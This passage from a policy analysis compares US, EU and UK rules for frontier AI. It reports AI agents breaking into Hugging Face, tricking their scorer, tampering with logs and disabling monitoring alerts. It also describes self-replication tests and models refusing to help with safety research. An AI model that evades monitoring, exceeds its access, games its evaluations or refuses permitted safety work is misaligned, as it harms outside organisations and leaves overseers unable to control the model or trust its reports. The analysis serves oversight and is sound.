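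The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January. The majority party decides what comes to a vote, and in September the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act on AI before its election recess. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

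Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, however, so the Democrats will need Republican votes. A few Republicans are interested. Senator Josh Hawley has a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, and Representative Nathaniel Moran has one with Lieu that would require a human-operated "kill switch". Maloy, also a Republican, backs SAFE. Obernolte might return to FRONTIER if Trahan restored some preemption, but many of the groups that signed the September letter would then oppose the bill.

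President Trump can veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. In September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", but two weeks later he signed an accord under which its steps might become law. Mandatory audits and incident reports would therefore be the easiest parts of these bills for the White House to accept, since six of the largest companies have already agreed to the audits. SAFE's power to limit the growth of AI capabilities is much harder to reconcile with Trump's promise not to stifle the industry, and it probably won't become law unless the White House changes its mind or a new president takes office in 2029.

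## California and New York

While Congress considers its bills, two states have already passed laws on frontier AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike Executive Order 14409, both laws place duties on companies that use powerful models only internally, though Congress could still override them.

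### What SB 53 requires

The act, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

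Large developers have most of the duties. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, and how it uses outside assessors. Catastrophic risk has the same meaning as in H.R. 9925, including the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

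Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The office coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can't obtain the reports, but from 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that doesn't name companies.

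The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it does not publish or report what the act requires, makes misleading statements about its safety practices, or fails to follow its own framework. A company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years spends $1 million about every two and a half hours. The act sets no civil penalty for smaller developers that fail to report an incident.

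SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a substantial danger to the public or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

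An engineer who builds research agents probably falls outside this group. A general California law protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but much of what might worry the engineer is legal.

### Models that stay inside the company

In SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. A company that keeps a model for its own staff therefore never has to publish a report on it. Other clauses do apply to unreleased models:

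- The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it secures unreleased models against theft. The clause on internal use specifically includes models that get around human oversight.
- Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose themselves.
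- The duty to report incidents covers every frontier model, and the reporting form asks whether internal use was involved.

If a company used an unreleased model to build the one it sells, the framework would have to cover the unreleased model. The summaries would have to cover it too if the company had assessed the model's risks. SB 53 would not delay that model's use, however, because it requires disclosure and sets no safety standard. Each company describes how it "approaches" the listed subjects and chooses its own thresholds for danger. It can lower its standards later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

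The act turns a company's promises into legal duties. If a company set a threshold for automated AI research in its framework and promised extra safeguards beyond it, California could penalise the company for breaking the promise. But a competitor could leave automated research out of its framework, since the act does not count faster research in itself as a catastrophic risk.

For the same reason, the summaries could leave out self-improvement entirely. Claude's share of Anthropic's AI research rose to about 26% over six months of 2026, and two quarterly summaries could have omitted this change if the company still judged the risk of a catastrophe to be low.

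The revenue threshold also leaves out well-funded companies that sell nothing and use all their models for research. Such a company would not count as large, however much it spent on training, so it would need no framework, send no summaries and face no penalty for hiding an incident. This is the kind of company most likely to pursue self-improvement without releasing anything.

### New York's version

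Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first RAISE Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds for compute and revenue, the same definition of an incident and nearly the same list of subjects for the framework. The main differences concern how the state administers the law:

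| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Schedule for summaries on internal use | Three months, or a period the developer chooses | Three months, or a period the office agrees to |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs |
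| General power to add reporting duties | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |

The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported that Hochul proposed it in January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that DIGIT has since opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January.

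Large developers must keep a current registration statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This is a little like licensing, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act lists no safety grounds for rejecting it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

### The July break-in and the duty to report

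In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, and some altered evaluation settings on OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype "not intended for release". SB 53 was already in force and covered this model, assuming its training took more than 10^26 operations.

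OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) and later defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident. Even if OpenAI had discovered this one on 7 July, it would have had until 22 July, so the public heard within the time limit. Under New York's stricter rule, if OpenAI had known enough by 13 July, its report would have been due on 16 July, five days before the announcement.

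A public announcement doesn't replace a report to the Office of Emergency Services, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one because the reports are confidential. OpenAI may not even have owed California a report. SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the internal numbers set in training), and this leads to death or injury.
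2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The July attack was plainly a loss of control, but it injured nobody. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is far short of $1 billion in damage. That leaves deception. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to trick the program that scored them and to tamper with logs, which is a fairly clear attempt to defeat monitoring. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking, not their honesty. But the state would still have to show that the behaviour materially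 raised the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that trying to cheat on a test did not.

In October, OpenAI disclosed a problem that fits the definition better. According to Boone, the company had found that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If any agent did so in ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply.

The best-known loss of control so far is a borderline case under California's law, which is a serious weakness in a law meant to warn the state about such events. H.R. 9925 would have avoided this problem because it counts loss of control during a test. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because New York defines an incident the same way California does.

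### What outside investigators added

The first reports described an attack by one or two agents. Five weeks later, METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly. About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The *Examiner* reported that the attack lasted six days, while California put it at about two and a half in its later complaint. Six days is close to the whole period that OpenAI defined as the incident.

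Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no information that was important to their conclusions. Anthropic, by contrast, heavily redacted METR's later assessment of it. But OpenAI did choose which week the investigation covered. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, complained that the investigators had limited access and only a few days.

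California would have learned much less from an incident report under SB 53. The form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved. A company that later learns more "may" amend its report but doesn't have to. If OpenAI had reported in July that one agent had broken into another company, believing it to be true, the act would not have required it to correct the report when the number rose to 700.

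The form also has no question about causes. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wanted the investigations to explain what motives drove the agents and how training had produced those motives, and it preferred that independent researchers do the work or at least review it (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). For a regulator concerned with self-improvement, the cause may matter more than the damage, because a company that uses a model to build its successor could pass on the tendency that led to the incident.

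### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the July attack "entirely foreseeable".

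The complaint relies on two laws that are older and broader than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and California cities and counties have used it against lead paint makers. Under SB 53, Bonta could seek penalties for missed reports, misleading statements or violations of the company's own framework. The older laws let the state challenge how OpenAI tests its models and ask a judge to order changes, even for models the company never releases.

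The most damaging allegation, as Xinhua reports the complaint, is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but had told the public about only 27. Some of the others may have been minor, and SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of them. A state that wants to know how often companies lose control of their agents therefore has a reason to define reportable incidents more broadly.

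OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

OpenAI is right that the problem is common. The Decoder notes that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. But this doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own record. The dispute over foreseeability is harder to judge. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) says that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block high-risk hacking. OpenAI needed to do this to measure what the models could do, but doing so also gave it reason to expect hacking attempts and to isolate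 the agents much more carefully.

The state also has to show that OpenAI's conduct interfered with a public right, but the July attack hit one private company. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure and the public, so the nuisance claim may depend on whether the court accepts a risk of future harm as sufficient.

The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement, the total could reach billions of dollars. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

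A court order about testing would matter more than the money, but getting one may take years. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and OpenAI can contest the facts, the law and any order.

### The two states on the four tests

California has an advantage in legal reach because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. New York's RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A model that a company trained in Texas and used only in San Francisco would fall outside the act until the company brought it to New York. This limit matters most for internal research models, which a company could keep off its New York staff's computers.

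New York could learn more about how large developers use and improve their models, because DIGIT can add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. Without a new law, DIGIT could ask every large developer what share of its research AI does, how fast its models are improving, and how it decides to expand their internal use. A company might object that this information has little to do with catastrophic risk, but DIGIT could reply that it can't judge a summary of internal risk without knowing what the models do.

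DIGIT may also share the summaries about internal use with other government bodies. SB 53 allows similar sharing only for incident and whistleblower reports. Narayan suggests that states could exchange confidential AI reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

Neither state is known to have a strong technical team for frontier AI. SB 53 doesn't require California's Office of Emergency Services to hire AI specialists, give it the right to test models, or appropriate any money. In New York, Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). His background suits registration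 and enforcement, but DIGIT will also need people who can judge a risk assessment.

New York at least has a way to pay DIGIT's staff, because the act lets the state recover all of DIGIT's costs from large developers. At the cost per person assumed earlier for CAISI, six companies splitting the cost of 40 staff equally would each pay about $1.7 million a year, a small expense for businesses of their size. The attorney general, Letitia James, has also set up a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate harms (StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026)).

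Neither act gives an official the power to halt training or internal use. In July, Hochul imposed a year-long moratorium on building large data centres, but it doesn't affect existing ones or those in other states. To act against a dangerous model, officials would have to go to court under more general laws, as Bonta did.

A proposed successor, the RAISE Act 2.0, would change this. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced it at the end of October. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), developers would report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated. They would also have 72 hours to report any significant increase in risk or in their ability to automate research. State-licensed examiners would check their safety practices. The bill would cover any frontier developer that had spent more than $1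 billion on its models over three years, which would close the gap for companies without revenue.

The bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing power a company uses for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. In July's case, DIGIT could have restricted OpenAI's research computing within weeks of the attack, while Bonta needed four months just to file suit. But DIGIT would have to know how much computing power was safe, which is much harder to determine than whether a company has filed its paperwork.

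The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when a new legislature takes office. If it passes, companies will probably challenge any limit on data centres outside New York, arguing that one state may not regulate business in another. The Trump administration could join them, since a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

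## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union regulates frontier AI through the AI Act, a 2024 law that mostly treats AI as a product. Its regulator, the AI Office, can test advanced models and restrict their sale, which officials in California and New York can't do. The Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has had these powers since 2 August 2026. Its first big cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents hacked outside organisations during internal tests. Both cases depend on whether a law about products covers what a company does with a model before selling it, or without ever selling it.

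### Models with systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", whose unusual capabilities could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. As amended in July, it also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms improve, whereas H.R. 9925, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would have allowed its own threshold only to be raised.

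A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Suppose a company plans a training run of 10^26 operations over 100 days at a steady rate. The run passes 10^25 on day 10, so the notice is due no later than day 24. But the company knew the run's size in advance, so the notice may be due before training starts. Neither California nor New York requires notice that a particular model is in training.

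Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks from its "development, the placing on the market, or the use".
- Report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

### The Code of Practice

A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how companies can carry out their duties under Article 55. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

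The safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess. One is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The chapter's list of sources of systemic risk also includes "capabilities to automate AI research and development" (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Signatories therefore have to test for these capabilities, whereas a company in California can leave the subject out of its safety framework. Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model they put on the market. The report has to explain how the company has used the model to develop other models, and outline how it intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

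Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life. They run lighter tests at preset points, such as after a certain amount of training compute, and a full assessment before release. They may continue to develop or use the model only if they find the risks acceptable, so a signatory that considered a half-trained model too dangerous would have to stop training it. This rule is stronger than anything in the White House accord, which doesn't require a company to pause while it fixes a fault. But each company decides what level of risk is acceptable, so the rule mainly restrains companies that already have strict standards.

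### Powers since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year for the power to enforce them. Its main powers are in four articles of the Act:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
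| 93 | Require safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Safety measures against a systemic risk require an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) warns developers that ignoring a request for information from the AI Office, giving inaccurate answers or refusing access to a model may itself lead to enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information the foundation of the system, because the Office cannot judge compliance without knowing what a model can do and how its developer trained it.

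The fines are much larger than those in the American state laws. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe 3% of it, or €600 million, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. But a well-funded laboratory that sells no products has no turnover, so its maximum fine is €15 million, which it could regard as a modest research expense.

### A model that the company never sells

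Suppose an American company trains model A with 10^26 operations and never sells it. Agents running on A write code and conduct experiments for a second model, B, which the company sells in Europe.

The Act covers B. The Commission told Tech Policy Press that the Act's duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On that view, the company has to assess B's risks while A is still helping to build it. If B were A with further training, A's time inside the company would also be part of B's life cycle. A company that trains B from scratch has a better argument that A is a separate model outside the Act.

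Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the rules for general-purpose models to companies that place such models "on the market". Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before they reach the market. A company that never sells a model can therefore argue that everything it does with the model is research before sale.

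The Act's preamble seems to support the company. Under Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes in part, the duties don't apply to a company's own model "used for purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected.

The argument that the Act covers A depends on the difference between a model and a system. An AI system is a model together with the tools, permissions and computers that let it do things. The Act covers a system as soon as a company puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A research agent built on A is such a system. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. This would apply to A even though nobody could buy it.

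Pistillo finds this route more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to cover internal use directly. The Commission's guidelines give the broader reading some support, since their examples of placing on the market include a model used for internal processes. But that reading would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, which the Act treats as separate events.

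The exception for internal processes is also weaker than it looks. If A checks every answer that B gives to customers, A is plainly essential to the service. If A only helped to build B, the company can argue that B works without it. The AI Office could reply that the company couldn't have made B without A, and this reply gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research. People could probably have done a quarter of the work on B themselves, though more slowly, but if A did nearly all of it, the company would struggle to call A inessential.

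The next sentence of recital 97 also helps the Office, because it states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Read on its own, "always" would override the exception for every model as large as A. The company would answer that no obligation is "relevant" to a model outside the law's scope.

A court would give all these sentences limited weight. Pistillo cites rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that a recital can help interpret a law but cannot override its articles. This weakens both sides' arguments, because the company's exception for internal processes and the rule that treats a built-in model as marketed both come from recital 97. Article 2(8) is binding, but it covers only activity before a system goes into service. On Pistillo's reading, it would exempt the company while it trained A but not once A's agents were in use.

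### The research exclusion

Article 2(6) separately excludes AI that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. This exclusion still applies after the company starts using the model, so it could be more useful to a company that keeps A for research.

The EU AI Act doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo looks for the boundary in the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under that regulation, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, a laboratory that trains a small model to be deceptive so that it can study deception is doing scientific research, while a company that uses AI to make training more efficient is doing product-oriented research.

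The analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. A discovery can also start as science and end up in a product. If A invents a new way for neural networks to learn, the company may publish it in a paper and then use it to train B.

Even with a broad definition of science, the company would have to show that research was A's only purpose and that it had developed A specifically for that. A general-purpose model that also answers staff emails or reviews contracts would fail this test. The company might do better with a dedicated research agent built on A, because the exclusion covers "AI systems or AI models" and the agent might qualify even if A did not. But if the company uses the agent to build B for sale, the agent's research is aimed at a product.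 Article 2(6) is therefore a poor defence for the company.

### Where the company uses the model

The company's best defence may be where A is used. Supplying a system for a company's own use triggers the Act only if the use is "in the Union". That condition is met if engineers in Dublin or Paris work with A, but probably not if only staff in California do.

The Act applies to some systems outside the EU if people use their output inside it, for example when European staff work with research results that A produced in California. But this rule covers systems, while the duties in Article 55 apply to models on the EU market. To connect the two, the Office would again need the rule on built-in models, which requires the system to be in service. The Office could also argue that B is A's output and that Europeans are using it. That would stretch the meaning of "output", since the Act's examples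 are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.

The Act clearly covers a model that a company sells in Europe, including its development. It arguably covers an unsold model that European staff use to build a product, and probably doesn't cover one that never leaves an American office. A company could therefore probably avoid the Act by keeping an unsold model off its European employees' computers. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. No court has yet ruled on the question.

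### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before announcing them, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

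Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation.

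Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because the agents were being tested and Article 2(8) excludes testing before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might respond by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The alleged violation would then be neglecting a duty that applies throughout the model's life, rather than running the test.

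This would work best for models already on sale. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models, including its flagship, Sol, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had already put Sol on the EU market, the exclusion for testing before release would no longer apply to it. The prototype that OpenAI held mainly responsible and never meant to release is a harder case because it resembles model A.

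Article 2(8) also has an exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion". The Commission could argue that a test meets this description once the agents reach the internet and attack a real company. OpenAI would answer that the phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and that it meant to keep its agents in a sealed environment. OpenAI's interpretation fits the wording better. But it would put a company that carefully plans a real-world trial under stricter rules than one that loses control of a laboratory test, which is unlikely to have been the aim.

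In an earlier case, in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to file an incident report that the Act required. If the Act required that report, Article 2(8) can't exclude everything that happens during testing. The Commission's view doesn't bind a court, though, and the Commission would also have to explain how it could fine a company for conduct in May or July, before its power to impose fines began.

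### What the Office can see

Before August, the Office depended on AI companies to offer access to their models. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* concluded that European regulators relied on such offers.

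The Office now has a better legal basis for visibility than any of the American bodies covered so far. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model through its programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission doesn't need the company's consent, unlike METR, which needed Anthropic's. Before requesting access, the Office can open a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

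The routine paperwork would still reveal little about A. The Code's report on a model is due when the company puts that model on the market, so a company that considers A exempt won't write one for it. B's report would describe how the company has used B to develop other models, but not necessarily what A did for B. B's technical documentation has to cover its training, so it should describe A's role at least partly. An official who noticed this could then ask about A, but the company would probably object that Article 2 puts A outside the Act.

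The Office could ask more directly about the pace of self-improvement. Since the Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, it would be reasonable to ask what share of B's development was done by AI, how fast internal models are improving, and how the company decides to give them more autonomy. The published rules don't require companies to report this information regularly. Article 78 also limits officials to data that is "strictly necessary", and a company could cite that limit to resist a broad request for its research records.

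### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office had 140 staff before the new powers took effect, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, Stan said the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. The office also gets help from the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and a cybersecurity unit elsewhere in the Commission.

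A third of the 36, working on nothing else, could run almost five assessments the size of METR's at Anthropic at the same time. But the unit also has to read companies' reports on their models, deal with incidents and prepare legal cases that OpenAI's and Anthropic's lawyers will contest. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

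Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, including members of a scientific panel that advises the Office, to evaluate a model. The panel can also issue a formal alert about a systemic risk, which may lead to an evaluation. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, with separate contracts for subjects such as loss of control and cyberattacks. Contractors can supply tests that the Office has no time to build, but they face the same shortage of specialists as the auditors under the White House accord, and some will also want work from AI companies.

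The Office therefore has enough technical capacity to investigate a few companies seriously, and more than California or New York is known to have. It is less clear whether the Office can measure how fast a company's research is accelerating. Unlike testing a model for dangerous abilities, measuring acceleration requires years of internal records on staff, chips and experiments.

### Stopping a model

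The Commission says it needs no new powers. When a reporter asked in September about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, a spokesperson replied that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

For a product on sale, that is largely true. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall B in the EU, and few companies would readily give up the European market. But the company could still use B in California to build the next model. The Commission also can't withdraw A from sale, because the company isn't selling it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and switched to another. When each model helps to build the next, the company will soon have a replacement anyway.

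Requiring safety measures could be more useful than banning sales. Pandit wants regulators to clarify what they can demand, and suggests cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the model's safety problems. This would restrain a research agent directly. The Commission could also let B stay on the market only if the company explained how it supervised A. That would give the Commission some influence over A without settling whether the Act covers A, but the company could challenge the demand in court as an attempt to regulate A indirectly.

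The Office's weakest point is its **power to stop in time**. The Act gives the Commission no express authority to halt a training run, and its procedures are slow. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, but a formal investigation may not open until January. Once opened, the Commission's investigations of large technology companies have often taken a year or more. By the time the Commission reaches a decision, the model could be several generations old.

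## The UK AI Security Institute and similar bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute has three years of experience with frontier models and more technical staff than the EU's AI Office, which has a few dozen people to test models. But the AI Office has broad legal powers, while no law requires companies to show the Institute anything.

### A research body inside government

The institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. That November, when the government hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. The institute does research and advises ministers, but it is not a regulator.

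In 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, roughly eight times what Congress allotted its American counterpart for 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector.

The institute also has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips. That is plenty for testing models and running safety experiments, but at typical efficiency the whole machine would need about a year and a half to perform 10^26 operations. The institute therefore could not reproduce a frontier training run to check a company's account of it.

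Under voluntary agreements, developers give the institute access to new models before release. Its staff measure what a model can do, try to defeat its safeguards and tell the developer what they find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the staff have identified dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent testers now use.

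### What its tests show about self-improvement

Several of the institute's published tests concern skills that a self-improving system would need. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published results from their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It completed 66% of the British software engineering tasks, compared with 64% for the next best model tested. In the American test, an agent had to make a machine-learning model faster or more accurate. Claude achieved 57% of the best human improvement, up from 48%.

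Progress since then has been much faster. The institute found that by December 2025 the best models completed more than 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023.

The institute has also tested AI systems' autonomy. RepliBench, which it published in April 2025, contains 86 tasks that an AI system might need to complete to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining computing power, stealing its own weights and installing itself on a new machine. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a score of 50% can mean that a model succeeds in only about 7% of single attempts. The models were weak at some essential steps, such as passing identity checks.

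In another test, closer to what happens inside an AI company, the institute set up Claude models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and looked for signs that they would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. If a company relied on such models for most of its research, safety work could fall behind even without sabotage.

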